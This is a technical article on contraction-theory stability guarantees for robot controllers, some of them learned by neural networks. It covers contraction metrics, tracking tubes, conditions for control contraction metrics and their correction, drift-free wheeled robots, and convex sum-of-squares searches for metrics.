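# Contraction-based stability guarantees for learned robot controllers, with known and unknown dynamics

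## What a contraction guarantee promises about a robot's motion

Contraction theory is a branch of control theory that gives conditions under which all the trajectories of a system converge toward one another. Roboticists use it to prove that a feedback controller will bring a robot back to its planned motion after a push or a bad start, and to calculate how fast. Since about 2020 they have also trained one neural network to act as the controller and a second to supply the main ingredient of the proof, a measure of distance that varies with the robot's state. The proof applies to the equations used to model the robot in training. A real robot follows them only roughly, and much of the difficulty in the subject comes from that difference.

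### State, input and reference

A robot's state, x, is the set of variables that describe its motion at one moment. Its control input, u, is the set of commands it receives, and its dynamics are the equation that gives the rate of change of the state, ẋ, from the two. Take a simple car, one of the models on which Sun, Jha and Fan (2020), in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, tested a neural-network controller. Its state has four variables: the position coordinates p₁ and p₂, the heading θ and the speed v. The inputs are a turning rate ω and an acceleration a, and the dynamics are

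ṗ₁ = v cos θ,  ṗ₂ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = ω,  v̇ = a.

The inputs enter these equations linearly. Engineers call such a system control-affine and write it as

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u,

where the drift f(x) is what the state does under zero input, and the input matrix B(x) fixes which variables the commands can push. For the car, f(x) = (v cos θ, v sin θ, 0, 0), while B passes ω to the heading and a to the speed. No command moves the position directly. To shift sideways, the car has to turn and then drive.

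A reference trajectory (x*, u*) is a history of states and inputs that satisfies the dynamics and that the robot is supposed to follow. A square corner taken at speed cannot be part of a reference for this car, because no finite turning rate produces it. Replaying the inputs u* would reproduce x* only if the car started exactly at x*(0) and nothing disturbed it. So in practice a feedback controller keeps measuring the state x and uses it to compute the command, u = k(x, x*, u*).

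Sun and colleagues, like many others, split the work between a planner and a tracking controller. The planner looks for a reference that reaches the goal without hitting anything, ignoring disturbances. The tracking controller then keeps the actual motion close to that reference. Manchester and Slotine (2015), in *Control Contraction Metrics*, describe the same layering in industrial plants as well as in robots. Engineers can build each layer separately, but the tracking controller has to cope with whatever reference the planner produces, including ones its designers didn't anticipate.

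### Why stability at a point is not enough

Aleksandr Lyapunov's classical method proves the stability of an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays put. It uses a Lyapunov function V(x), which, like energy, is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling along every trajectory, the state ends up at the equilibrium. This result suits a robot arm that has to hold a pose.

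A car on a winding road has no pose to hold. Its target moves, and a proof about one target need not carry over to the next. Manchester and Slotine give an example with two state variables:

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂² + u,  ẋ₂ = −6x₂ + 2x₁x₂.

Under the feedback u = −x₁² − x₂², the function V = x₁² + x₂² falls at least as fast as e^(−4t) from every starting point, so the origin is globally exponentially stable. But with zero input the system also has equilibria at (3, √3) and (3, −√3), and staying at either one is a valid reference trajectory. A state that starts with x₂ = 0 keeps x₂ = 0 whatever the input, so no controller can make it track either of these references.

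A changing reference also acts on the closed loop as a time-varying input, and a system with a stable equilibrium may respond badly to inputs. *A remark on the converging-input converging-state property* cites examples in which the equilibrium is globally stable without input, yet the state diverges under an input that fades to zero. Input-to-state stability, a stronger property, rules this out by bounding the distance from the equilibrium in terms of the size of the input. Even with this property, individual trajectories can be pathologically sensitive to perturbations, according to *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025).

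Tracking calls for a statement about pairs of trajectories. A system is incrementally exponentially stable if there are positive constants R and λ such that any two of its trajectories, ξ₀ and ξ₁, satisfy

‖ξ₁(t) − ξ₀(t)‖ ≤ R e^(−λt) ‖ξ₁(0) − ξ₀(0)‖.

Incremental stability is stronger than ordinary stability for nonlinear systems, but the two are equivalent for linear systems, as *Backstepping design for incremental stability* (2010) points out.

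For a robot, the two trajectories run under the same controller with the same reference and differ only in their starting states. The guarantee becomes a tracking result if the controller returns u* whenever x = x*, because the reference is then itself a trajectory of the closed loop and every other trajectory must converge to it. Sun and colleagues build this condition into their network by making the command u* plus a correction that is zero when x = x*.

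### From neighboring trajectories to a bound

Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine gave contraction theory its modern form in 1998, but the idea is older. Jouffroy, in *Some ancestors of contraction analysis*, traces it to papers by D. C. Lewis from 1949 and 1951 and judges that the first already contained most of the results. Seifert, Opial and Hartman published their own versions between 1958 and 1961, Seifert and Opial apparently without knowing of Lewis's work. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, trace it further back, to Banach, and also credit Krasovskii and Demidovich. On Jouffroy's reading, Lohmiller and Slotine shifted the emphasis to the behavior of tiny displacements. These displacements follow linear equations even when the robot's dynamics are nonlinear, so the tools of linear control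 apply.

The derivation starts from the closed loop, meaning the robot with its controller attached. Write it as ẋ = g(x, t), where the dependence on t comes from the moving reference. Pick two trajectories that are infinitesimally close at the same moment. The difference between them, δx, is the virtual displacement. Subtracting one equation from the other and keeping the first-order term gives

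δẋ = F δx, with F = ∂g/∂x.

F is the closed-loop Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of ẋ with respect to x. Its entries change as the robot moves, so the displacement follows a linear time-varying system. This system is exact because the displacement is infinitesimal and the higher-order terms vanish, unlike in ordinary linearization, which ignores those terms for a finite error.

With the identity matrix as the metric, the displacement δx is measured by its ordinary Euclidean length, and the squared length δxᵀδx changes at the rate δxᵀ(F + Fᵀ)δx. If F + Fᵀ ⪯ −2λI at every state, meaning that F + Fᵀ + 2λI has no positive eigenvalue, then the squared length falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and the length at least as fast as e^(−λt).

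This test is simple but often too strict. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, apply it to the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁² − x₂, which converges exponentially to the origin. The test fails at the point (0, 2) because a small displacement in x₁ grows there at rate 1, so neighboring trajectories separate before they come together. For the car, the test fails under any controller. The velocities v cos θ and v sin θ do not depend on the car's position, so the length of a displacement purely in position initially neither grows nor shrinks.

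The remedy is to measure the displacement δx by V = δxᵀM(x)δx, where the contraction metric M(x) is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that varies smoothly with the state x. Its off-diagonal entries can couple position and heading, so that a car to the left of its line counts as closer when it points back toward the line and as farther away when it points away from it. The entries must also vary with the heading, because to reach a line to the north, a car turns left if it is driving east and right if it is driving west.

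Differentiating V brings in one new term, because the ruler changes as the robot moves:

V̇ = δxᵀ(Ṁ + FᵀM + MF)δx.

Here Ṁ is the rate of change of M along the trajectory. Suppose that at every state, and for every reference in question,

Ṁ + FᵀM + MF + 2λM ⪯ 0.

Then V̇ ≤ −2λV, so V falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt) and the length √V at least as fast as e^(−λt). This matrix inequality is the contraction condition. Designing or training a contracting controller comes down to satisfying it, and verifying one comes down to checking it. (Whether a given robot admits any such controller is a separate question, which Manchester and Slotine's control contraction metric conditions address from the model.)

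So far the result covers only infinitesimal gaps, but the car may be half a meter off. To extend it to finite distances, we connect x*(0) to x(0) by a geodesic, the shortest curve between them under the metric, and treat each point on the curve as the start of its own run with the same controller and reference. The curve moves and bends over time. Each infinitesimal piece of it is a virtual displacement, so each piece shrinks at rate λ or faster, and so does the curve's total length. The moved curve is generally no longer a geodesic, but the geodesic between its endpoints is at most as long. The distance L between robot and reference under the metric therefore satisfies L(t) ≤ e^(−λt) L(0).

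What remains is to convert back to ordinary distance. If the eigenvalues of M(x) lie between m₁ and m₂ at every state, then L(t) is at least √m₁ times the ordinary distance at time t. At the start, L(0) is at most √m₂ times the ordinary distance, since the straight line is one of the candidate curves. Therefore

‖x(t) − x*(t)‖ ≤ √(m₂/m₁) e^(−λt) ‖x(0) − x*(0)‖,

which is incremental exponential stability with R = √(m₂/m₁). (Manchester and Slotine's first theorem prints this ratio upside down; their discussion after it has it the right way up.)

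A trained controller typically satisfies the inequality on a bounded region at best. The argument then holds only if the whole moving curve, not just the reference, stays inside that region. Lohmiller and Slotine's theorem, as Jouffroy restates it, gives a sufficient condition using a ball of constant radius, measured in the metric and centered on the moving reference. If the ball always stays inside the contraction region, any trajectory that starts in the ball remains in it and converges to the reference.

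Tsukamoto and colleagues include a proof of the converse, that a system whose displacements all shrink exponentially has some metric that satisfies the condition. A search for M may therefore fail because of a limitation in the search rather than a problem with the controller.

### Rate and overshoot in numbers

The contraction rate λ has units of one over time and sets how quickly the bound decays. The overshoot R is the factor by which the error may initially grow. R is partly slack in the proof, but it also reflects how the robot physically moves. For example, a car that starts to one side of its line has to turn toward it, which creates a heading error before the position error has shrunk much. The error's length under the contraction metric falls the whole time, even while the ordinary error grows.

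With λ = 0.5 per second and eigenvalues of M between 0.1 and 10, the overshoot is √(10/0.1) = 10, and the bound is 10e^(−0.5t) times the initial error. These values are realistic, since Sun and colleagues aimed for them in training on six of their nine robot models. The bound is still about 3.7 times the initial error after two seconds. It falls below the initial error only after ln 10 / 0.5, or about 4.6 seconds, and takes another 4.6 seconds to reach one tenth of it. So a valid proof of exponential convergence does not rule out the robot being farther from its reference after four seconds than it was at the start. With λ = 1, which Sun and colleagues chose for the car, the bound falls below the initial error after about 2.3 seconds.

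Simulated errors tend to overshoot by less than the bound's factor of 10. For each of four models, Sun and colleagues fitted an exponential envelope to the simulated run with the largest overshoot, and the fitted overshoots for their controller were between 2.9 and 4.0. These figures describe only a sample of runs, while the factor of 10 would be proven if the inequality holds and the eigenvalues stay in range.

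The overshoot R also depends on the units of the state, so it is hard to interpret without them. The car's state mixes meters, radians and meters per second, and ‖x‖ adds up their squares. Converting the positions to centimeters changes the eigenvalues of M, and usually R, but not λ.

### Disturbances and the tube

Suppose now that something pushes the robot throughout its run, so that ẋ = g(x, t) + d(t), and that the size of the push never exceeds ε. Join the reference to the robot by a curve, as before. The reference end receives no disturbance, the robot end receives all of it, and the points between receive a proportional share. Feedback shrinks the curve at rate λ, while the disturbance can stretch it by at most √m₂ ε per unit of time:

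L̇ ≤ −λL + √m₂ ε.

The two effects balance at L = √m₂ ε/λ. Solving the inequality and converting to ordinary distance gives

‖x(t) − x*(t)‖ ≤ R e^(−λt) ‖x(0) − x*(0)‖ + (Rε/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

The first term is the earlier bound, which decays to zero. The second increases toward Rε/λ. This limit is the radius of the tube, the region around the reference in which the robot is guaranteed to remain once the initial error has died out. With an overshoot R of 10 and a rate λ of 0.5 per second, the radius is 20ε.

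Because ε bounds a rate of change, a sideways slip of 5 centimeters per second gives the car a tube 1 meter in radius. Doubling the contraction rate λ or halving the overshoot would halve that radius. To stay inside the tube from the first moment, a robot has to start well within it. An initial error of at most ε/λ, here 10 centimeters, is enough.

The formula applies only when the disturbance has a hard limit. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so Tsukamoto and colleagues instead bound the expected squared distance, which in turn gives a bound on the probability of a large error. Model error can also count toward ε. *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues, 2021) treats the errors of a learned controller this way.

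The radius Rε/λ is an upper limit and can be loose. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems with Robust Control Contraction Metrics* designs the metric to limit the effect of disturbances, and proves, under mild assumptions, that the resulting tubes are tighter than those from an earlier analysis based on control contraction metrics.

### What the bound leaves to the planner

The guarantees above concern only the distance between the robot and its reference. If the reference runs into a wall, a good tracking controller will drive the robot into the wall too. Contracting systems can also have unbounded solutions. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example ẋ = −x + e^t, which is contracting because any two solutions approach each other exponentially at rate 1, yet every solution grows without limit.

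The planner has to avoid collisions by using the tube as a safety margin. In *Robust Online Motion Planning via Contraction Theory and Convex Optimization*, Singh and Majumdar compute a controller and a fixed-size tube before the robot sets out. The planner then finds a path around obstacles as the robot meets them. A tube with a radius of 1 meter rules out any gap narrower than 2 meters plus the robot's width. *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2020) illustrates how a robot can collide if the planner ignores this margin. The feedback keeps the robot inside its tube, but the tube is too wide to fit between the obstacles, so the robot can still hit one.

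The derivation also assumes that the controller knows the exact state and that the motors carry out its commands exactly. When a car at full steering lock is commanded to turn more sharply, it no longer follows the closed-loop dynamics ẋ = g(x, t) used in the proof. In *Safe Motion Planning with Tubes and Contraction Metrics*, Lopez, Tsukamoto and colleagues (2021) account for motor limits by placing a tube around the control input as well as the state. The planner can then choose references that leave the controller enough steering and acceleration to make corrections.

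## Checking whether a robot model can have a control contraction metric

The contraction condition applies to a closed loop, so testing it requires a controller. Manchester and Slotine derived a related condition that depends only on the model's f and B and a candidate metric M(x). A metric that satisfies this condition is a control contraction metric (CCM), and they show how to build a converging controller from it. Some robot models have no CCM. A short hand calculation can often show this, and it is worth doing before training a network for days to find one.

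### What a CCM would prove

A system is universally exponentially stabilizable if, for every reference trajectory that satisfies its equations, some feedback controller drives the state to that reference exponentially from every starting point, with a rate λ and overshoot R that do not depend on the starting point. *Control Contraction Metrics and Universal Stabilizability* (Manchester and Slotine, 2013) introduced the idea for applications where the target changes in real time.

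"Every reference" is a lot to ask. For a car it includes standing still and reversing as well as driving forward. The planar system from the previous section,

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂² + u,  ẋ₂ = −6x₂ + 2x₁x₂

does not have the property. A controller can stabilize its origin, but no input can move the state off the line x₂ = 0 to the equilibria at (3, ±√3). It therefore cannot have a CCM that is valid everywhere.

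### The weak condition

Take two neighboring states separated by a displacement δx, and let the controller send them slightly different commands, u and u + δu. The displacement then follows

δẋ = A δx + B δu, with A = ∂f/∂x + Σ uᵢ ∂bᵢ/∂x,

where bᵢ is the i-th column of B. Its squared length under the metric changes at the rate

δxᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA)δx + 2 δxᵀMB δu.

The controller chooses δu. If δxᵀMB is not zero, a large enough δu in the right direction makes the last term as negative as we like. If δxᵀMB is zero, δu has no effect on the length, and the displacement has to shrink without help. This gives the weak CCM condition. For every state x, every input u and every nonzero δx,

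if δxᵀMB = 0, then δxᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM)δx < 0.

The eigenvalues of M must also stay between two positive constants, as before.

The equation δxᵀMB = 0 means that δx is orthogonal to every input direction under the metric M. The choice of M therefore partly determines which displacements must shrink without help from the control input. For a car, a sideways offset shrinks by itself only if the heading also points back toward the line, and a well-chosen M makes that combination of offset and heading the orthogonal one.

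For calculations it is easier to use the dual metric W = M⁻¹ and the vector η = Mδx. The orthogonality condition becomes ηᵀB = 0, which no longer contains the unknown metric. Let B⊥ be a matrix whose columns span all such vectors η. The weak condition then reads

B⊥ᵀ(−Ẇ + AW + WAᵀ + 2λW)B⊥ ≺ 0,

meaning that the matrix on the left has only negative eigenvalues. (W enters linearly, which is why a computer search for it can be a convex problem.)

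This inequality implies an equality. Both Ẇ and A contain the input u, so the left side is a part independent of u plus a term proportional to each uᵢ. Because the condition must hold for arbitrarily large inputs of either sign, the coefficient of each uᵢ must be zero. *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"* (Manchester and Chaffey, 2017) makes this point about the equivalent inequality in M.

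The planar system shows how to use the equality. Its input pushes x₁, so B⊥ = (0, 1)ᵀ and the condition concerns only the lower-right entry of W, which we can call w. The hidden equality says that w cannot depend on x₁. On the line x₂ = 0 everything else drops out except

2w(2x₁ − 6 + λ) < 0.

Since w is positive, this holds only for x₁ below 3 − λ/2. When x₁ exceeds 3, a small displacement in x₂ grows regardless of the input or the choice of metric.

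### The strong conditions

The input terms vanish on unactuated displacements under the weak condition, but they can still be present in other directions. Manchester and Slotine also give a stricter pair of conditions that removes them altogether. For a metric that doesn't depend explicitly on time, the conditions are:

- C1: if δx ≠ 0 and δxᵀMB = 0, then δxᵀ(∂_f M + (∂f/∂x)ᵀM + M ∂f/∂x + 2λM)δx < 0.
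- C2: for each input i, ∂_bᵢ M + (∂bᵢ/∂x)ᵀM + M ∂bᵢ/∂x = 0.

Here ∂_f M is the rate at which M changes as the state moves along f, and ∂_{bᵢ} M is the rate at which it changes along bᵢ. C1 is the weak condition with the input set to zero.

C2 requires that when two neighboring states receive the same command and move along any bᵢ, the distance between them under the metric stays the same. Such a bᵢ is a Killing field of the metric. Rotation about an axis is a Killing field on a sphere, for example, because it preserves the distance between any two points. Under C2, even an aggressive maneuver in the reference input u* cannot increase the distance between neighboring trajectories.

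In return for the extra restriction, the controller becomes simple. By a result in matrix algebra called Finsler's theorem, C1 is equivalent to the existence of a scalar function ρ(x), the multiplier, for which

∂_f M + (∂f/∂x)ᵀM + M ∂f/∂x − ρMBBᵀM + 2λM ≺ 0.

The feedback for a small displacement is then δu = K δx, with gain K = −½ρBᵀM. To compute the command, the controller starts from u* and adds up these corrections along the geodesic from the reference to the robot. Because K does not depend on u, the sum is an ordinary integral. Any larger ρ also works, so the proof still holds if the gain is higher than necessary.

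C2 can be too strict. If the inputs directly drive the last m state variables, so that B is a zero block above an identity block, C2 requires M to be independent of those m variables. For the car with state (p₁, p₂, θ, v), M then cannot depend on heading or speed. But the car's metric has to vary with heading, as the previous section explained, so the car fails C2 if it may face in any direction. The weak condition is more lenient here because its hidden equality restricts only the position block of W. Sun and colleagues train their metrics with this version, in which the equality applies only to the unactuated directions.

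### A two-variable example by hand

Manchester and Slotine give a system that is small enough to check completely:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − x₁³ + x₂²,  ẋ₂ = u.

Try the identity matrix as the metric, M = I. Since M and B are both constant, every term in C2 is zero. The displacements orthogonal to B are multiples of (1, 0), and for them C1 becomes

2(−1 − 3x₁²) + 2λ < 0,

which is true for every λ below 1. So M = I is a CCM.

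To get a controller we also need a multiplier ρ. The matrix in the multiplier inequality is symmetric, with diagonal entries −2 − 6x₁² + 2λ and −ρ + 2λ and off-diagonal entry 2x₂. A 2-by-2 symmetric matrix has only negative eigenvalues exactly when its diagonal entries are negative and their product exceeds the square of the off-diagonal entry. The second requirement is

(2 + 6x₁² − 2λ)(ρ − 2λ) > 4x₂²,

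and it is hardest to meet at x₁ = 0.

Manchester and Slotine use ρ = 1 + 2x₂². With λ = 0 and x₁ = 0, the left side is 2 + 4x₂², so the inequality holds everywhere, though only barely when x₂ is large. With λ = 0.1, it fails at x₁ = 0 once |x₂| exceeds about 1.9. A smaller λ makes it fail farther out, but every positive λ fails somewhere. This multiplier therefore shows that displacements shrink, but doesn't give a single exponential rate for the whole plane.

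The fix is a slightly higher gain. With ρ = 1 + 3x₂² and λ = 0.25, the diagonal entries are −1.5 − 6x₁² and −0.5 − 3x₂². Their product is at least

1.5 × (0.5 + 3x₂²) = 0.75 + 4.5x₂²,

which is always more than 4x₂². The rate of 0.25 is therefore valid at every state. (The same multiplier works for rates up to 1/3.)

The gain on x₂ is −½(1 + 3x₂²), and the gain on x₁ is zero. Under M = I geodesics are straight lines, so adding up the corrections means integrating this gain from x₂* to x₂:

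u = u* − ½[(x₂ + x₂³) − (x₂* + x₂*³)].

The command equals u* when the robot is on its reference, as it should. Both eigenvalues of M are 1, so the overshoot R is 1 and the error shrinks from the start, at least as fast as e^(−0.25t). If the disturbance has size at most ε, the tube has radius 4ε.

The cubic term arises because x₂ is squared in the first equation. A small difference in x₂ changes ẋ₁ by about 2 times that difference near x₂ = 1 and about 20 times near x₂ = 10. A linear feedback corresponds to a constant ρ, which violates the inequality under this metric once x₂ is large enough.

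### The correction to the original theorem

Manchester and Slotine's first theorem stated that the weak condition is enough for universal exponential stabilizability. Manchester and Chaffey found a counterexample with a single state variable:

ẋ = −x + x²u.

With M = 1, the product MB is x², which is zero only at x = 0. There the weak condition is −2 + 2λ < 0, so the system passes for any λ below 1. But holding x = 1 with u = 1 is a valid reference, and no controller can bring a state from x = 0 to 1, because the input has no effect at x = 0 and the state stays there.

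The proof fails at the step that sums the small corrections along the curve from the reference to the robot. For the closed loop to contract toward x = 1 at rate λ, a state below 1 must increase at a speed of at least λ(1 − x). With λ = 0.5, this requires an input of 55 at x = 0.1 and 5,050 at x = 0.01. Each small correction exists, but their sum grows without limit as the curve approaches x = 0.

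Manchester and Chaffey repair the theorem with an extra condition. Write Hᵢ for the left side of C2, which measures how much input i stretches lengths. There must be a continuous function ψ(x, δx) such that, for each input,

|δxᵀHᵢδx| ≤ ψ δxᵀMBBᵀMδx.

The factor multiplying ψ measures how strongly the inputs can act on the displacement. So wherever this factor approaches zero, the stretching must shrink at least as quickly. In the counterexample, the stretching is proportional to x and the factor is proportional to x⁴. ψ would therefore have to grow like 1/|x|³ near zero, which no continuous function does.

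Few people will need to check this inequality directly. Manchester and Chaffey prove that it holds whenever B has full column rank everywhere, meaning that its m columns are linearly independent at every state. They also prove that it holds whenever C1 and C2 do, because Hᵢ is then zero. All the examples in the original paper satisfy C1 and C2, so the correction doesn't affect them.

### Models that always have one, and models that may not

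With this repair, a CCM is sufficient for universal exponential stabilizability. It is not known to be necessary, and in *Control Contraction Metrics, Robust Control, and Observer Duality*, Manchester and Slotine (2014) do not expect it to be in general. For some classes of models, though, a CCM always exists.

The main such class is feedback linearizable systems. These are systems that a smooth change of variables z = θ(x), together with a feedback u = α(x) + β(x)v with β invertible, turns into a linear system that the new input v can control. Linear systems of this kind have a constant metric X, and the CCM condition survives both the change of variables and the feedback. Translating back gives the metric

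M(x) = ΘᵀXΘ, with Θ = ∂θ/∂x.

If Θ stretches some directions without limit or flattens them toward zero, the eigenvalues of M may not stay between fixed bounds, and then the overshoot factor R has no finite value. It is worth checking Θ over the robot's operating range before quoting a value for R.

A system can have a CCM without being feedback linearizable, as the two-variable example above shows. At x₂ = 0, a small change in x₂ has no first-order effect on x₁, and the linear form needs one to steer x₁. Contraction does not require that effect because x₁ settles by itself.

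A CCM also exists for standard models of robot arms with a motor at every joint. The 2014 paper constructs one using the arm's inertia matrix and a form of proportional-derivative control. This result doesn't cover most drones and walking robots, because they have fewer motors than degrees of freedom.

Manchester and Slotine showed in 2013 that a layered system also has a CCM if a stabilizable linear system drives one that is already contracting. The two-variable example has this structure, with x₂ driving x₁. An analogous result for ordinary Lyapunov stability is much harder to obtain, and they say this difficulty led to the development of backstepping, a method that designs controllers one layer at a time.

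A model outside these classes may or may not have a CCM. If it has none, that may not matter if the task requires less than universal stabilization. In *Virtual Control Contraction Metrics*, Wang, Tóth and Manchester (2020) note that CCM requirements can be too strict, for example when a robot only has to settle at a family of fixed set points. They define exponential stability for a chosen set of references and design controllers through an auxiliary system that contracts even where the real one does not.

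### A car without drift

A common model of a small wheeled robot has three state variables, the position (p₁, p₂) and the heading θ. The inputs are the forward speed v and the turning rate ω:

ṗ₁ = v cos θ,  ṗ₂ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = ω.

Nothing moves when the inputs are zero, so f = 0. All the terms of C1 that involve f disappear, and what is left is

2λ δxᵀMδx < 0.

M is positive definite, so the left side is positive for every nonzero δx. With three state variables and two inputs, there is always a nonzero δx to which C1 applies, so the condition cannot hold. The weak condition also fails, because it must hold for every input, including u = 0. The same argument applies to every model with f = 0 and fewer independent inputs than state variables, regardless of network size or training time.

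This model turns up in work on CCMs. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, fit it to a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled research robot, with f = 0 and a measured coefficient for each row of B. The CCM condition stated in the same paper is impossible for that model. (Sun and colleagues' method failed to track the path on this robot, though the experiment does not isolate the reason.)

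Making speed a state and acceleration an input gives the four-variable car, which does have drift. Its heading and speed now determine how the position moves when the inputs are zero. Small changes δθ and δv alter the velocity by G(δθ, δv)ᵀ, where the columns of G are (−v sin θ, v cos θ) and (cos θ, sin θ). As long as v is not zero, these columns point in different directions and G has an inverse. We can then write down a metric that satisfies the weak condition. Let the position block of W be the identity and the block that couples position to heading and speed be −cG⁻¹, for some constant c larger than λ. The condition reduces to

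2(λ − c)I ≺ 0,

which is true. In words, W pairs each position offset with exactly the heading and speed offsets that shrink it at rate c.

This stops working at v = 0, where G has no inverse because turning a stationary car does not change its velocity. For a sideways offset, the condition again requires a positive number to be negative, and this time no other choice of W avoids it. At low speeds, the heading entry of W has to grow roughly like c²/v² to keep W positive definite, so the proven overshoot gets worse as the car slows. A guarantee based on this metric therefore needs a minimum speed.

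None of this means that wheeled robots can't follow paths. A car that is off to one side of its line while driving along it can steer back, since its forward motion turns a heading error into sideways movement. Walsh, Tilbury and colleagues, in *Stabilization of Trajectories for Systems with Nonholonomic Constraints*, give an explicit control law that makes such systems converge exponentially to a feasible reference from nearby starting points, and they apply it to a car-like robot. (A nonholonomic constraint restricts a robot's velocity without restricting where it can eventually go, like wheels that cannot slide sideways.)

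One controller cannot cover every reference. *Obstructions to the existence of universal stabilizers for smooth control systems* (2005) discusses Brockett's nonholonomic integrator, a standard drift-free system with such a constraint. A continuous feedback law can make it converge to any persistently exciting reference, which is roughly one that keeps moving enough. A constant reference is not persistently exciting, and no continuous feedback that depends on the state alone can stabilize it. Feedback that also varies with time can stabilize a single constant reference. But the paper proves that even time-varying continuous feedback cannot stabilize all references once the set includes ones that are not persistently exciting. So for a delivery robot that drives, stops at a door and drives off again, a claim of exponential convergence throughout is suspect. The stop probably needs its own controller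 and its own stability argument.

### The checks in order

The following order puts the cheap tests first.

1. Input rank. Compute the rank of B(x) over all the states the robot may visit. If it always equals the number of inputs, the weak condition is enough. A boat's rudder is a typical exception, because its turning force disappears when the boat has no speed through the water. In that case use C1 and C2, or check Manchester and Chaffey's extra inequality.

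2. Drift. Set u = 0 and look at the directions the inputs cannot push. If f is zero and the rank of B is less than the number of state variables, stop, because no CCM exists. Otherwise look for particular states where the drift no longer helps, such as standstill for the four-variable car. It often helps to test these states before choosing any form for W.

3. Actuated directions. Find out which state variables the inputs push directly. Many models have a B with zeros in its upper rows and an invertible m-by-m block at the bottom. For these, Sun and colleagues make the upper-left block of W independent of the last m state variables, and the hidden equality then holds automatically. Their model of a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, does not have this form, so the equality has to become part of the search.

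4. Bounded inputs. The theorem assumes inputs of any size, and real motors have limits. In the two-variable example with the reference at rest at zero, the controller commands −505 when x₂ = 10. If the motor can deliver only 50 in either direction, the formula is usable up to |x₂| of about 4.6. Limits can also help, because the inequality then has to hold only for the allowed inputs. If the forward speed of the three-variable car never drops below some positive minimum, the car can satisfy the weak inequality after all. But the controller's corrections must respect that minimum too, at every point on the curve between reference and robot.

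5. Region of validity. Write down the set of states where the conditions hold, and check that it contains the references, the robot and the geodesics between them. The planar system with the unreachable equilibria satisfies C1 and C2 with M = I wherever x₁ < 3 − λ/2. For λ = 1 that is the half-plane x₁ < 2.5, which includes the equilibria at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and leaves out the two that cause the trouble. A reference near (2, 0) can therefore have a valid guarantee, but only for starting points close enough to keep the robot to the left of x₁ = 2.5.

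## Computing a metric and its controller from a known model

After a model passes these checks, the next step is to find a metric for it. The multiplier inequality from the previous section is hard to solve numerically because its term ρMBBᵀM multiplies the unknowns M and ρ. Rewriting the inequality in terms of the dual metric W = M⁻¹ removes this product.

### A convex problem in W and ρ

Multiply the whole inequality by W from the left and from the right. The awkward term becomes ρBBᵀ. The term W(∂_f M)W becomes −∂_f W, because the product WM is always the identity and so doesn't change as the state moves. The result is

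−∂_f W + (∂f/∂x)W + W(∂f/∂x)ᵀ − ρBBᵀ + 2λW ≺ 0.

The inequality is now linear in W and ρ, so the set of solutions is convex and a convex solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The other requirements are also linear in W. C2 becomes ∂_bᵢW − (∂bᵢ/∂x)W − W(∂bᵢ/∂x)ᵀ = 0, and the eigenvalue limits become (1/m₂)I ⪯ W ⪯ (1/m₁)I. Only the rate λ has to be fixed beforehand, because it multiplies W. In practice, the designer solves the problem for several values of λ and compares the results.

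Lyapunov methods lack this advantage. A control Lyapunov function is a function of the state that some input can always decrease. Manchester and Slotine point out that the set of such functions for a nonlinear system may be non-convex or even disconnected.

The search needs the model in four places:

- The drift f appears in ∂_f W, the rate at which the metric changes as the state drifts.
- The Jacobian ∂f/∂x appears twice, because the drift stretches and turns displacements.
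- The input matrix B appears in ρBBᵀ, and again in the feedback gain K = −½ρBᵀW⁻¹.
- The derivatives ∂bᵢ/∂x appear in C2.

The search for a metric and controller needs a model with accurate slopes as well as accurate values. Suppose a designer replaces sin θ with θ − θ³/6 to get a polynomial model. At θ = 1 radian, the value is off by 0.008, but the slope is off by 0.04, about five times as much.

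### Polynomials and grids

The problem is convex but infinite-dimensional. The unknowns W and ρ are functions of the state, and the inequality must hold at every state. A computer can handle only finitely many variables and constraints.

The designer writes ρ and each entry of W as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, usually all monomials up to some degree. This leaves finitely many unknowns, the weights, and the problem stays convex because they enter linearly. Manchester and Slotine name two options for handling the constraints, gridding and sum-of-squares programming.

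Gridding imposes the inequality at a finite set of states. It works for any model whose f, B and derivatives a computer can evaluate, but it does not prove that the inequality holds between the grid points.

Sum-of-squares programming covers all states at once. Call the left side of the inequality F(x). It has only negative eigenvalues if −yᵀF(x)y is positive for every x and every nonzero vector y. When f, B, W and ρ are polynomials, this expression is a polynomial in x and y, and it can't be negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials. The two-variable example from the previous section shows what such a proof looks like. With W = I, ρ = 1 + 3x₂² and λ = 0.25,

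−yᵀFy = 6x₁²y₁² + ½y₂² + (3/2)(y₁ − (4/3)x₂y₂)² + (1/3)x₂²y₂².

Every term is a square with a positive coefficient, and at least one term is positive unless y = 0, which proves the inequality on the whole plane. To find such expressions automatically, a solver writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a vector of products of monomials, and searches for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. This search is a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem.

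The test is sufficient but not necessary. Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so a valid metric can exist even when the program finds none.

The amount of computation depends on the number of monomials of degree at most d in n variables, which is C(n+d, d). The table uses a quadratic W, an inequality of degree 4 in x, and 10 grid points per axis.

| State variables n | Monomials in each entry of W | Unknown weights in W | Rows of Q | Grid points |
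|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 28 | 588 | 168 | 1 million |
| 12 | 91 | 7,098 | 1,092 | 1 trillion |

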